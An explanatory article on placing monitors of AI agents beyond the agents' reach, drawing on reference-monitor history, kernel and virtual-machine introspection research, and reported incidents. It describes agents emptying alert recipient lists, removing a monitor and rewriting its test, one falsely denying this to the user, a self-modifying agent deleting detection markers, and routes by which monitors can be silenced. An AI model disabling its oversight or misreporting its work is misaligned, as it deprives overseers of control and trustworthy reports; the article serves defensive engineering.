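# Tamper-resistant monitoring: placing verification outside the system it checks

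## What it means for a monitor to stand outside what it monitors

Tamper-resistant monitoring means running checks on a computer system from a place where the system cannot change them. It began in computer security, where engineers had to guard against users and the programs they wrote. AI developers now need it for AI models that run commands and edit files with little supervision.

Suppose a company has an AI model tidy up a software project overnight. A small script records every command the model runs in a text file, so that an engineer can review them in the morning. The file sits in the project folder, where the model has permission to change anything. In the morning, the file lists forty harmless commands. The engineer cannot tell whether the model ran forty commands or forty-three, because a command that deletes lines from the file can also delete its own line. This could happen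 without any intent to deceive, since a model told to clear out clutter might delete half the log as clutter.

In a different setup, the model works inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real one, called the host. The host records each command before passing it in, and keeps the record on a disk that the virtual machine cannot reach. The engineer finds the same forty lines in this log. A line could be missing only if the host had a fault or the model had found a way out of the virtual machine, and she can estimate how likely those are without first deciding whether to trust the model.

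An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools it can act with, such as a shell (a program that takes typed commands), files or a network. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs its tool calls and returns the results. A monitor is a component that observes a system's actions and records, reports or blocks them; the one in the example only records them. The base layer is the hardware, firmware and software that the monitor depends on beneath the AI system. After the move, it includes the host's operating system, the program that runs the virtual machine, and the disk.

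The trusted computing base includes the monitor and all other hardware and software whose failure would break the security guarantee. "Trusted" here means that people have to rely on these parts, whether or not the parts are trustworthy. If the harness passes commands to the recorder, the harness is part of the trusted computing base. If the log is in the project folder, the agent is part of it too, because the log is accurate only if the agent leaves it alone. The engineer would then have to assume that the agent behaved well before using the log as evidence of its good behaviour.

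### Three requirements from 1972

The standard account of what such a check must be like comes from a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported a panel of specialists' finding that no commercial system could safely allow this. The existing controls were meant to contain accidents, and a hostile user with permission to write programs could alter the operating system to bypass or disable them.

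The panel called this threat the "malicious user", meaning someone who already has legitimate access. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, explained that the term avoids arguments about motives, since the defence is the same against a foreign agent and a disgruntled employee. This reasoning applies fairly well to AI agents, because we can ask what a model could do to its log without settling whether it has motives. Anderson also observed that a user's power over the machine grows with his freedom to program it, and that confining him to a narrower set of commands reduces the threat without removing it. An agent with a shell has close to the most freedom a user can have.

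The panel's remedy was the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the reference monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the program's user may do. The list is like a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and the permitted operations, such as reading or writing, in each cell. Anderson required the mechanism that makes this check to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured".

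It is a little unclear who had the idea first. Roger Schell, the Air Force major who managed the study, said in *Roger Schell on long-term computer security research* (2014), an interview with the research institute MIRI, that the panel defined the reference monitor concepts. The computer scientist Peter Denning said in 2008 that Anderson had acknowledged a 1972 conference paper by G. Scott Graham and Denning as a source. Denning credited Jack Dennis of MIT, and thought that Dennis had probably got the idea from discussions there. Both accounts can be right, since a panel can define concepts that other people thought of, and Anderson did take his sample table of permissions from the Graham and Denning paper.

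Anderson thought it self-evident that the mechanism must be tamper-proof. If someone can alter the check, by program or by hand, its results guarantee nothing. It is less obvious what counts as part of the check. UC Riverside's *Security Principles* (2025), a set of course slides, extends the requirement to all code and data that can affect the reference monitor, including the policy it enforces. Ordinary operating systems don't meet this requirement, because a process can change its own permissions. A user may set a private key so that only she can read it, but a program running under her name can undo the setting. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in the 1970s that no general procedure can determine whether a forbidden access will ever become possible in systems of this kind. UC Riverside teaches that the remedy is a policy only trusted administrators can modify. An agent that runs under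 an engineer's own account has the engineer's power to change permissions, which is much more power than most tasks require.

"Always invoked" means that every action is checked. Irvine, in *The Reference Monitor Concept as a Unifying Principle in Computer Security Education*, explains that if there is a gap, a program can bypass the mechanism and violate the policy even though the mechanism itself still works correctly. Anderson added that if the check is turned off for some programs, perhaps because they could not work otherwise, those programs count as part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. Each exemption therefore enlarges the trusted computing base, often by more than the person granting it realizes.

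Rushby writes in *Brian Randell and Computer Security* that the orthodoxy of 1979 required a monitor to be "tamperproof, nonbypassable, and correct", and that keeping it small made strong assurance of correctness feasible. Anderson had little faith in the alternative of hiring a team to break in and then repairing the flaws it found. If the team gets in, the owner learns of some flaws but cannot know whether there are others. If it fails, the owner still doesn't know whether the system is secure, though no team known to the panel had failed. Irvine adds that the vendors' repairs usually introduced new flaws, which the teams soon exploited.

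Anderson applied the requirements to a real machine, the Honeywell HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware had a bounds register, which kept a user's program inside its own stretch of memory. But the program had to call the operating system to read or write a file, and most of the operating system ran with the bounds check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself is treated as the check, then the check had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely. It was not tamper-proof either, since several teams had already broken in. An AI agent can be in the same position as the Honeywell user when it has no permission to open a file but can ask a harness with wider permissions to open it.

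It is unclear how fully anyone can meet all three requirements. Irvine calls them necessary and sufficient for enforcing access controls securely, but she also calls the concept an ideal that real systems fall short of. She considers the objection that more secure systems would exist by now if the approach worked, and answers that customers who know no better accept insecure products and that managers will not pay for security customers do not demand. This explains why vendors seldom tried, but it is weaker evidence that they would have succeeded with software of the size people want to run.

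When developers use a second AI model as the monitor, nobody can test it completely, because it consists of billions of learned numbers. But they can use a small component to intercept actions, store the records and do the blocking, with the model's verdict as one input. Someone still has to check that component, preferably someone with no stake in the result.

### Four senses of "outside"

Whether a monitor is outside the system it checks depends on what the agent can do to it, and the monitor's location is a poor guide to that. A monitor on a distant server is within the agent's reach if it fetches its settings from the agent's project folder, while a monitor on the same processor may be out of reach if the hardware keeps the two apart. The agent may also have some powers over the monitor and not others.

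A monitor stands outside an agent only if the agent can't change the monitor's code or settings. Engineers tend to protect the code and forget the settings. Suppose a monitor reports only the commands on a list, and the agent can edit that list. If the agent empties it, the monitor will keep running but never report anything.

A monitor is only partly outside an agent's control if the agent can't change it but can stop it. For example, the monitor's code and settings may be read-only, but if it runs under the same user account as the agent, on most systems the agent can end its process. An agent may also be able to stop a monitor by using up disk space the monitor needs.

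*Choosing what reaches the monitor.* The host in the opening example records every command it passes in. Suppose the agent writes and runs a script of two hundred steps. If the agent sent the script as a command, the host records its text, but if the agent downloaded it or assembled it from pieces, the record may contain only one line with the script's name. The agent has then controlled how much the engineer will learn, even though nobody has tampered with the recorder and it has not missed a command. A monitor that relies on the agent's own account of its actions has the same weakness to a greater degree.

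A monitor also needs control over who receives its reports. It may be sound in every other respect and still fail because it sends its warnings to a mailbox that the agent sorts as part of its job. Anderson's three requirements do not cover this case, and did not need to, because a reference monitor blocks a forbidden access immediately, whether or not anyone reads its reports. A monitor that only reports has no effect until a person or another program acts on the report. Anderson did assume protected communications between users and the system, along with reliable user identification, physical security and working hardware. Irvine lists further items to protect, including the log, the mechanism that writes it, and the tools that condense it into something readable. If an agent can edit those tools, it may be able to keep an important entry from reaching anyone, even if the full log is intact.

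Protection also comes in two strengths. An agent cannot modify a tamper-proof record, but it can modify a tamper-evident one if it leaves a trace that a checker can find. For example, if the host numbers the lines of a log, anyone who checks the log can see that line 17 is missing, provided that the agent cannot renumber the rest. A monitor that has to stop a secret file from leaking must be tamper-proof, because finding evidence of tampering afterward does not undo the leak. Tamper-evidence may be enough for a log that people read the next day. "Tamper-resistant" is a more cautious term for the first kind of protection, since enough effort might defeat it.

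### What an "all clear" is worth

A small calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose 1% of an agent's runs involve misbehaviour, and an intact monitor catches 90% of those runs and never raises a false alarm. Suppose also that a silenced monitor looks just like an intact one with nothing to report, so that the engineer gets an "all clear" from both. The figures are invented, though AI developers have reported real cases of weakened monitoring. Over 10,000 runs, 100 of which involve misbehaviour, the results are these:

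| Misbehaving runs that silence the monitor | Alarms | "All clear" reports | Misbehaving runs among the "all clears" | Chance of misbehaviour after an "all clear" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 9,910 | 10 | about 0.1% |
| Half | 45 | 9,955 | 55 | about 0.55% |
| All | 0 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

With an intact monitor, an "all clear" lowers the engineer's estimate of the chance of misbehaviour from 1% to 0.1%. If misbehaving runs silence the monitor half the time, about half of that reduction is lost. If they always silence it, the "all clear" carries no information and her estimate stays at 1%.

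In general, let *p* be the share of runs that misbehave, *d* the share of those that an intact monitor catches, and *s* the share of misbehaving runs that silence it. A misbehaving run then produces an "all clear" with probability 1 − *d*(1 − *s*), and a well-behaved run always produces one. By Bayes' rule, the chance of misbehaviour after an "all clear" is

*p*[1 − *d*(1 − *s*)] / [1 − *pd*(1 − *s*)].

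When *s* is 1, the detection rate drops out and only *p* remains. Buying a better detector changes nothing in that case.

An engineer would see only the alarm column, and she would draw the wrong conclusion from it. If alarms fell from 90 to 45, the agent would seem to have improved, and if there were none, it would seem perfect. She can measure *d* by planting known misbehaviour and counting how much the monitor catches, but she cannot work out *s* from the reports, because runs that silence the monitor look like good runs. As long as she cannot rule out tampering, she has to discount the reports, even if no run has ever touched the monitor. Separation brings *s* close to zero by design, so she no longer needs to assume anything about how the agent behaves.

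The middle row still has some value, because an editable log will catch many honest mistakes. Similarly, the commercial systems of 1972 gave some protection against accidents and, in Anderson's judgement, virtually none against deliberate attack. But the average doesn't show which runs get through. If the runs that silence the monitor are also the ones with the most serious problems, the 45 alarms will mostly be for minor ones.

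With tamper-evidence, each silencing of the monitor leaves a visible gap that the engineer treats as an alarm. If half of the misbehaving runs still silence the monitor, she has 50 gaps and 45 ordinary alarms, and only 5 misbehaving runs remain among 9,905 "all clears", or about 0.05%. That is a lower rate than with the intact monitor, because interfering with the monitor now exposes the run. The benefit depends on gaps being rare otherwise. If ordinary faults lose the report in 1% of the well-behaved runs, she faces about 150 gaps, two thirds of them from well-behaved runs, and people stop investigating gaps after a few weeks of this.

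Isolating a monitor does not make it better at detecting misbehaviour. If a monitor that no agent can tamper with catches only 10% of misbehaving runs, the chance that a run it clears has misbehaved is about 0.9%. That is worse than the 0.55% for the good monitor when half the misbehaving runs silence it. An engineer with a week to work on a monitor might do better to improve its detection than to isolate it further, depending on which is weaker.

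Isolating a monitor also does not determine what it should look for. Irvine stresses that the reference monitor concept does not address whether a policy is appropriate, and that a customer who asks only for "security" has yet to say with respect to what. She lists inference from statistical databases among the problems that fall outside the concept. Suppose a clerk may ask for average salaries but not for any individual's salary. He asks for the average of a department of ten people, then for the average of nine of them, and calculates the tenth person's salary. Both queries are permitted, so a monitor that checks each one separately will allow them, however well it is protected.

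## Find what the AI system can change, then choose a layer it cannot

Before deciding where to put a monitor, an engineer has to find out what the agent can change, checking both the monitor program and the files, lists and permissions elsewhere that it depends on. The agent may need to edit some of these for its ordinary work. An engineer who asks only whether the agent can edit the monitor will probably think of the program alone and answer no.

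### The inventory

The list includes the monitor's code, the libraries it loads, and the script that starts it. It also includes the monitor's settings, which control what actions it examines, how suspicious an action must look before it raises an alarm, and whether it is on. Many teams find it convenient to keep these settings in the same repository (the shared folder of code and its history) as the product, but a coding agent needs write access to that repository to do its job.

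The list of people who receive alerts needs its own entry. It may be one line in a file or the membership of a chat channel, and often nobody thinks of it as part of the monitor.

Software teams also write automatic tests that run whenever someone changes the code, and one of these may fail if the monitor is missing. Such a test works well against accidents but less well against an agent that also maintains the tests, because the agent decides whether a failure means that the change is wrong or that the test is out of date.

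The engineer then lists the data the monitor reads and the passwords and keys it uses to log in to other services, such as the system that pages the security team. If the agent can read these credentials, it can send messages in the monitor's name. If it can revoke them, the monitor will keep running but won't be able to report.

Finally, an AI system may be able to change the launch settings of new workloads, which are programs or groups of programs that a computing platform starts and runs as a unit. Agents now start many of these themselves. On Amazon's cloud, the monitoring service GuardDuty attaches its monitor when a task starts, as AWS's *Deploying the security agent to Amazon ECS on Fargate* explains, so the code inside the task cannot control this. But a customer can choose to monitor only clusters of tasks that carry a certain tag. AWS's *Managing automated security agent for Fargate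 (Amazon ECS only)* tells these customers to restrict who can modify the tags. An agent with permission to edit them can switch off monitoring for a whole cluster without changing the monitor itself.

For each of the seven items, the engineer asks whether the agent can write to it directly or through something else it controls. To test direct access, she logs in with the agent's account and tries to add a harmless mark to each item. Indirect access takes longer to check, because she has to trace what writes to each item, and what writes to that, until she reaches something the agent cannot influence. For instance, the settings file may be read-only for the agent, but a nightly job rebuilds it from a template in the repository. The agent can then change the settings by editing the template and waiting for the job to run.

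A person who approves changes may end the chain, but only if she would notice the change that matters. An engineer who reviews two thousand changed lines at the end of the day may not see the line that removes a recipient. Subagents, which are agents that another agent starts and gives work to, lengthen the chain because the parent agent can ask them to write anything they have permission to write.

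### Two agents that weakened their monitoring

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened the company's internal monitoring while doing ordinary coding work. The monitoring looks for misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what people intended. AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* describes an earlier version, in which a second AI model reviewed the agents' interactions and flagged departures from the user's intent or company policy.

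Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* gives the most detailed English account of the two cases. On 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol was building evaluation tasks from feedback that employees had left in a Slack channel. The researcher had told it not to post anything in Slack while it searched. The misalignment monitor in the agent's pipeline later stalled, 82 messages after that instruction according to SMARTmania's Czech report *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring*. The agent at first concluded that the instruction did not cover automatic safety alerts, and a subagent agreed and warned against silencing them. Then the agent reversed itself and ordered the subagent to suppress the alerts. The subagent emptied the recipient lists and made suppression a condition for saving any result. The monitor kept recording its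 findings, but no person received an alert. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

In the other case, a user asked an agent running the model GPT-6 Astra to copy part of a program from a reference version without changing the existing tools. The reference version had no monitor. Another agent had told Astra never to disable monitoring, but when Astra handed the job to a subagent, it loosened this to monitoring "as appropriate" to the reference code. Astra and the subagent then took the looser wording as permission to drop the monitor. The resulting changes removed the code that connected the user's program to the monitor and replaced the test that required monitoring with one that required its absence. Astra reported the work finished without mentioning any of this, and when the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, it said it had not. Reuters dates the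 incident to 6 October, while ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) gives that as the date it was discovered.

Set against the inventory, the two cases look like this:

| Item | 3 October (GPT-6.1 Sol) | 6 October (GPT-6 Astra) |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor's code | No reported change | No reported change |
| Settings | Suppression of alerts became mandatory | The program lost its connection to the monitor |
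| People alerted | Agents emptied the lists | No reported change |
| Tests that require the monitor | No reported change | Agents reversed the test |
| Data the monitor reads | No reported change | With the connection gone, the monitor received nothing from the program |
| Credentials | No reported change | No reported change |
| Launch settings | No reported change | No reported change |

OpenAI also reported several other cases that belong in the last row, in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off. None of these cases involved the monitor's own code, so protecting only that code, even perfectly, would not have prevented them.

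The case of 3 October also shows how an agent gets such permissions. It was repairing a pipeline that included the monitor, and the alerts were part of the monitor. Nobody seems to have specifically given it control over safety alerts. To keep an agent from changing the recipient list, a company may have to assign monitoring repairs to someone else, even when the agent would finish sooner.

OpenAI did not place either case in P0, its highest severity class and the only one that pages its security team immediately, and nothing stopped either run automatically. OpenAI already required a reviewer called Auto-Review for all internal use of its coding agent Codex, and the reviewer was already supposed to block attempts to get around security measures. After the two cases, OpenAI gave it specific instructions to detect and block attempts to disable misalignment monitoring. This improves the reviewer's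 judgement of each edit, but as OpenAI describes the change, the agent still has permission to make the edit, so blocking it depends on the reviewer recognizing it. OpenAI also intends to require a safety case for monitoring, a documented argument that the monitoring is adequate, for every category of workload, and to automatically terminate any workload that doesn't meet this requirement. If a separate service does the terminating, a workload that loses its monitor will be stopped regardless of which file the agent edited.

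OpenAI has not settled on an explanation. The agents may have misread their instructions, either through excessive zeal or because they did not grasp why monitoring matters. Or the models may tend to evade monitoring and look for reasons to justify doing so. Some evidence supports each explanation. Both agents started from real instructions that could be stretched to cover their actions, and the Sol agent left the monitor's record in place, which would be odd if it wanted to hide something. But both considered whether to keep the safeguard, and the Sol agent overrode a correct warning. Astra's false answer is hard to explain as a misreading because the user's question was unambiguous.

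OpenAI plans to tell the two explanations apart by running paired evaluations, restarting agents many times from the same point to see how they continue, and probing the models' activations (the numbers inside a model as it computes). A paired evaluation compares two versions of a task that differ in one respect. The reference code might lack a monitor in one version and a mundane component, such as a spelling checker, in the other. If agents drop both equally often, they are probably copying too faithfully. If they drop the monitor more often, a tendency to evade becomes a more likely explanation.

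The answer matters much less for the inventory than for training. As with Anderson's "malicious user", an engineer can close off a recipient list without knowing why an agent would empty it. But the reason does affect how long she can leave an item open. A misreading affects a given item only when some task happens to lead there, whereas an agent that tends to evade monitoring would probably find the open items sooner.

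At OpenAI, where a monitor runs seems to have affected how easily it can be switched off. According to SMARTmania, switching off monitoring is difficult in Codex because the monitor runs in the service that handles requests to the model, which the agent cannot reach. SMARTmania says it is easier in evaluations, where there is a legitimate way to run without monitoring because weaker models such as GPT-6 Luna do not require it.

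### What coding agents can write

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the coding agents developers run on their own machines already function as operating systems (a view it calls "Agents as Operating Systems"). Such an agent starts processes, manages files, loads extensions and keeps notes between sessions. In a conventional system, the kernel (the core of the operating system) runs in ring 0, the processor's most privileged mode, while ordinary programs run in ring 3. An agent has no such internal division. The user's request, a web page and a downloaded extension all reach the same model, and by default whatever the model outputs runs with the user's full authority.

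Li and his co-authors looked for agent counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. They found full counterparts for 11 and none for 65. They judged 26 to be "degraded", meaning that the function exists but its protection depends on the model following an instruction, or on a check that another route bypasses. They consider this the most dangerous verdict because the system appears to have protection. The remaining 14 exist but work differently, like an audit log that the audited program can rewrite. Only four of the 11 full counterparts protect anything, and all four are at the boundary between agent and host.

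The figure of 65 needs some care because it gives a missing debugger the same weight as a missing audit trail, and because 84 of the verdicts rest on the researchers' own analysis of documentation and design. When they tested 25 mechanisms by experiment, 16 verdicts held, 7 needed a more precise description, and 2 changed from missing to degraded. If the untested verdicts changed at the same rate, at least half of the 116 mechanisms would still be missing.

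The thirteen experiments used Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, the coding agents of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each in a fresh container with no route to the internet. (A container is an isolated environment that shares the kernel of the machine it runs on.) All three agents used the same model, GPT-6.1 Sol. In some runs, a script issued the tool calls instead of the model, which shows whether the harness blocks an action regardless of what a model would choose to do. An engineer can use the same method for her inventory without waiting for a model to misbehave.

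Li and colleagues found that in the mode that bypasses permission checks, each of the three agents wrote to its own settings file in all five runs. Gemini CLI also did so in a more restricted mode. They note that this shows the file is writable, not that the program adopts the change. Under every harness, a process could also read the environment variables of another process belonging to the same user. These variables often hold keys, so a monitor that runs under the agent's account shares its credentials with the agent. In all 45 runs that tested subagents, they could write outside the project folder exactly when their parents could. The agents could also get around a refusal. In each of five runs with a real model, Gemini CLI used the shell to write a file outside the project folder, and in four of those runs it did so after its file tool had refused.

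When something happens in all five runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true frequency still extends down to 57%. This uncertainty matters little for the inventory, because one success is enough to show that an agent can write an item. It matters more for the refusals, because an agent that failed to write an item five times may succeed on the sixth.

A prompt rule telling the agent to leave the monitor alone does not reliably protect a writable item. Li and colleagues checked such rules against Anderson's three requirements and concluded that they meet none. Such a rule is not always invoked, because the model may not follow it. It is not tamper-proof, because it shares the model's input with the text it is supposed to control, and text from a file or a web page can override it. Nobody can verify it, because its effect depends on the model. The Astra case fits this rather well, since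 the rule never to disable the monitor existed only as text and lost its force when one agent rewrote it for another.

Models usually follow instructions, and often behave sensibly without them. In the same experiments, the model preserved someone else's simultaneous edit to a file in all 99 valid runs, although in most cases no mechanism forced it to. A forged date in a note changed no action in 30 runs, because the agents checked the system clock. Such behaviour is useful, and a prompt that encourages it takes little effort to add. But the monitor is there to check this behaviour, so the engineer cannot also count it as part of the monitor's protection.

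### The data a monitor reads

A monitor with sound code and settings will still produce wrong results if the agent controls the monitor's inputs. These inputs are the hardest item on the inventory to protect, because the monitor needs information about the agent, and the agent produces much of that information.

The same problem occurs in the operating system kernel. When a program asks Linux to open a file, a security module turns the request into a query (who wants to do what to which file) and compares it with a policy. In *TALISMAN*, Capobianco, Zhou and colleagues studied whether untrusted programs could distort this query. Two of the three modules they examined, AppArmor and Tomoyo, identify a file by its pathname. Some file systems accept "FOO" as a name for a file called "foo", so the module may check the rule for one name while the file system opens the file with the other. In that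 case the policy and the comparison are both correct, but the query identifies the wrong file.

Their tool traced 351 arguments to such queries through 145 functions and could verify the integrity of 80% of them. The rest needed manual review, though many were probably harmless. The researchers also found that a module sometimes skips its check because of a property of the file, which is risky if a user can set that property. Adding checks at run time took less than 0.14 microseconds for each module, apart from one function. The same remedy applies quite directly to agents. The monitor should identify a file, a program or a user by something the agent did not choose. For example, the harness should report which file the system opened, because the name the agent typed shows only what it asked for, which may differ from what it got.

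An AI agent's monitor is often a model that reads text, much of it written by the agent. Li and colleagues examined the permission monitors built into Claude Code and Codex CLI. Both receive the text of the action they judge. The Codex CLI monitor also receives tool output and the agent's justification, and it stores its verdict in a file that the agent can write to. The team tested the monitors with faults such as an empty reply or a dropped connection, and the monitors blocked the action in all ten combinations of monitor and fault. The study did not test how easily an agent could write text that persuades a monitor to approve something harmful.

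The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) is a coding agent that rewrites its own program to improve its scores. In one experiment, researchers detected false claims of tool use by looking for special markers in the agent's logs. One version of the agent removed the markers, against instructions, and so got a perfect score without fixing the false claims.

A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning also depends on data the model writes. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading such monitoring in some tests than the older GPT-6 Astra. Partly for this reason, developers look for data that the agent does not write. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a layered system at OpenAI that starts with probes on the model's activations. Reviewer models then read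 its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can go through the whole transcript. An agent cannot edit its activations with a shell command, although later training may change the patterns that the probes were built to find.

OpenAI tested the layered system by replaying the recorded activity of a group of its agents that had escaped their test environment in July 2026 and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. The test is good evidence about detection but provides none about tampering, because the monitor was not running when the agents acted and they could not react to it.

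The engineer can list the monitor's inputs and note what writes each one. The agent writes its reasoning and justifications, a web page or another program supplies tool output, and the kernel keeps its own record of which files a process opened. The list should also include the time of day. When a tool returned a forged time, the three coding agents accepted it in all 15 runs, so a rule such as "no deployments before Monday" should get the time from another source.

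### Where a monitor can run

After the inventory, the engineer knows what she has to move out of the AI system's reach and must decide where to put it. A monitor can go in six places, and for each she needs to know who can modify it there, what it can observe, and what resources it will require.

A rule in the prompt is hardly a monitor, because anyone whose text reaches the model can weaken it with a few words.

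Monitors usually run in the harness, because every tool call passes through it. A monitor there has access to the command, its arguments, the task and often the model's stated reason. Developers can add one in a day using hooks, which are points where the harness runs an outside program before it carries out a tool call. But the monitor can't observe what a script does once the harness has started it. If the harness runs on a developer's laptop under the developer's account, the agent can often modify the monitor. If the monitor runs instead in the service that passes requests to the model, the agent would have to break into another machine to modify it. That service receives every request and reply, but only the results sent back from the agent's machine show what happened there.

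The kernel handles every file a program opens, every process it starts and every connection it makes, so a monitor in the kernel can record what a script and all its descendant processes do. An ordinary user account cannot alter the monitor, but an administrator, or an agent running as one, can. Many agents do run as administrators inside their containers because that makes installing software easier. A container shares its kernel with the host, so the monitor's protection depends heavily on how strictly the host limits what an administrator in the container may do. The kernel is also very large, and a flaw anywhere in it may expose the monitor. Monitoring usually slows the system only slightly. Engineers spend more of their time handling the volume of events, since a few minutes of building software can produce many thousands.

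A network gateway is a separate machine through which the agent's traffic has to pass. Only the gateway's administrators can change it. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied* reports that on 16 October 2026 three US bodies (NIST, the NSA and CISA) advised operators to route the network access an agent needs through a monitored gateway. A gateway can record where traffic goes and how much there is, but most traffic is encrypted, so it can read the contents only if the operator arranges for it to decrypt them. That takes more work and creates a machine that holds everyone's secrets. A gateway also can't monitor what the agent does locally, so it would not have detected either of OpenAI's October cases, except perhaps by showing that alerts had stopped.

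Separate hardware puts the monitor furthest from the system it checks. In 2004, Nick Petroni and colleagues described Copilot, a card that plugs into a computer and reads its memory without help from the computer's own processor or operating system. It detected twelve real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder by altering the kernel, each within 30 seconds of installation, and it slowed the machine by less than 1%. To modify such a monitor, someone needs physical access or a way to replace its software. Copilot checked memory only at intervals, so it could miss a change that was made and reversed between checks. The larger drawback is that someone has to buy the cards, install them and program them for each type of system, which a company that rents its computers usually cannot do.

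The host beneath a virtual machine falls between the last two layers in overhead. An agent with administrator rights inside the virtual machine still has no rights over the host. To reach the monitor, it would have to find a flaw in the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines, or obtain credentials for the host. Virtual machines use extra memory, start more slowly and run somewhat slower, but many operators already accept these drawbacks for other reasons.

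### Bytes and purposes

In 2003, Tal Garfinkel and Mendel Rosenblum of Stanford University described how to detect intruders through virtual machine introspection, which means examining a virtual machine from the hypervisor beneath it. *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* addresses a tradeoff between visibility and safety. A program that looks for intruders from inside a computer sees a great deal, but an intruder who takes over the computer can disable the program. Watching from the network is safer but reveals much less. The hypervisor provides the virtual processor, memory and disk, so a monitor there can inspect all of them, and it can also pause the machine or step in when certain events occur.

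A monitor on the host, though, sees the virtual machine's memory as raw bytes. A monitor inside the machine can get a list of running programs from the kernel, but the host monitor has to reconstruct that list. It needs the address where this version of the kernel keeps its record of the first process, and it translates that address into a position in the virtual machine's memory. It then reads the bytes there and uses the kernel's layout to identify the program's name, its owner, and the address of the next record. It follows these addresses from record to record until it returns to the first. A kernel update may change the layout, and the monitor will then misread the records until someone corrects its description of the layout.

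Researchers call the distance between raw memory and these meaningful objects the semantic gap. A monitor at a lower layer is harder for an agent to alter, but it has to do more work to interpret the data it reads. That data may still be unreliable, because the software inside the virtual machine writes it. If that software has full control of its kernel, it can rearrange the records to mislead the monitor.

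Garfinkel and Rosenblum used the gap to detect hidden programs. One part of their prototype, Livewire, requested a list of running programs from the virtual machine and compared it with the list Livewire had reconstructed from memory. If a program appeared only in the reconstructed list, something inside the virtual machine was hiding it. An engineer can check an agent the same way, by comparing its report of its actions with a record the agent did not write. The user who asked Astra about the monitor could have answered the question by comparing the code before and after.

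AI agents introduce a further gap, between operations and purposes. The host may reconstruct perfectly that a process called bash wrote 4,000 bytes to a file, but that record doesn't show whether the agent was writing the data analysis the user asked for or a program to send the user's data elsewhere. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses "semantic gap" in this second sense. Tools in the harness record the model's stated intentions but can't follow the other programs that a shell command starts. Tools in the kernel record everything those programs do, without showing its purpose.

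AgentSight is designed to join the two views using eBPF, a Linux facility that runs small, checked programs inside the kernel. One program reads the traffic between the agent and its model where the encryption library handles it unencrypted. Another records the processes the agent starts, the files it opens and the connections it makes, and discards events from unrelated programs. A separate process then matches the two streams by looking for events in the agent's family of processes, events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply from the model, and filenames, web addresses or commands that appear in both. A second language model reads the combined record and judges whether the actions fit the task.

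In one trial, a web page with hidden instructions led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server in the middle of building a program. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model concluded that the actions did not fit the agent's stated goal. Zheng and colleagues also measured how much the tool slowed Claude Code down, with three runs of each task with AgentSight and three without:

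| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The average overhead is 2.9%. For writing code, the difference was about one second, and a model's response time can easily vary by that much between runs, so three runs are too few to give precise figures, though they make a large overhead unlikely. The figures exclude the cost of the second model, which the researchers call a key challenge and reduce by running the analysis in the background. Because that analysis arrives after the event, AgentSight in this form records and reports but does not block.

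The researchers describe the boundaries they observe as tamper-proof. That holds for an agent with an ordinary account, but one with administrator rights on the same machine could stop the tool. The evidence for detection is also weaker than the evidence for timing, because it comes from a single attack and the paper gives no false-alarm rate. Half of what the second model reads is still text that the agent's model wrote. The design handles this better than most because the other half comes from the kernel, so a false statement of purpose has to fit the recorded actions.

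### Choosing

The choice of layer depends mainly on the most powerful permission the agent has or could plausibly obtain. An agent with an ordinary account cannot change a monitor in the kernel. If it can act as administrator, the monitor has to run beneath the virtual machine or on another machine. Some agents now manage the hosts themselves and can change a monitor there too, so the operator needs separate hardware or a service that other people run.

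A single monitor in the lowest layer will seldom be enough, because it has little information about the purpose of the agent's actions. Two monitors usually work better. One runs in the harness or the model service and reads the agent's commands and its reasons for them. The other runs in a layer the agent cannot alter, where it keeps the record, holds the recipient list and raises an alarm if the first monitor stops reporting. On 3 October, such a check outside the agent's pipeline could have alerted someone when the recipient lists became empty, however the agent interpreted its instructions.

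| Where the monitor runs | Who can modify it | What it sees | What it costs | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Anyone whose text reaches the model | Only what the model attends to | Almost nothing | To reduce mistakes; never count it as a monitor |
| Harness on the agent's machine | Often the agent itself | Tool calls, arguments, stated reasons | Little; a model as reviewer adds fees and delay | When you need to know purposes and another layer guards its files |
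| Service that handles model requests | The staff who run the service | All requests and replies, but few direct effects | Little for the agent's user, more for the provider | When the agent has wide rights on its own machine |
| Operating-system kernel | Administrators, including an agent that is one | Files, processes and connections, also those of scripts | 0.4% to 4.9% of running time in AgentSight's tests | When the agent has an ordinary account |
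| Host beneath a virtual machine | The host's administrators | Memory, disk and traffic as bytes | Extra memory, some speed, upkeep after kernel updates | When the agent is an administrator inside its machine |
| Network gateway | The gateway's administrators | Destinations and volumes; contents only if it decrypts | A separate machine and the work of decryption | When the main risk is data leaving or outside systems coming under attack |
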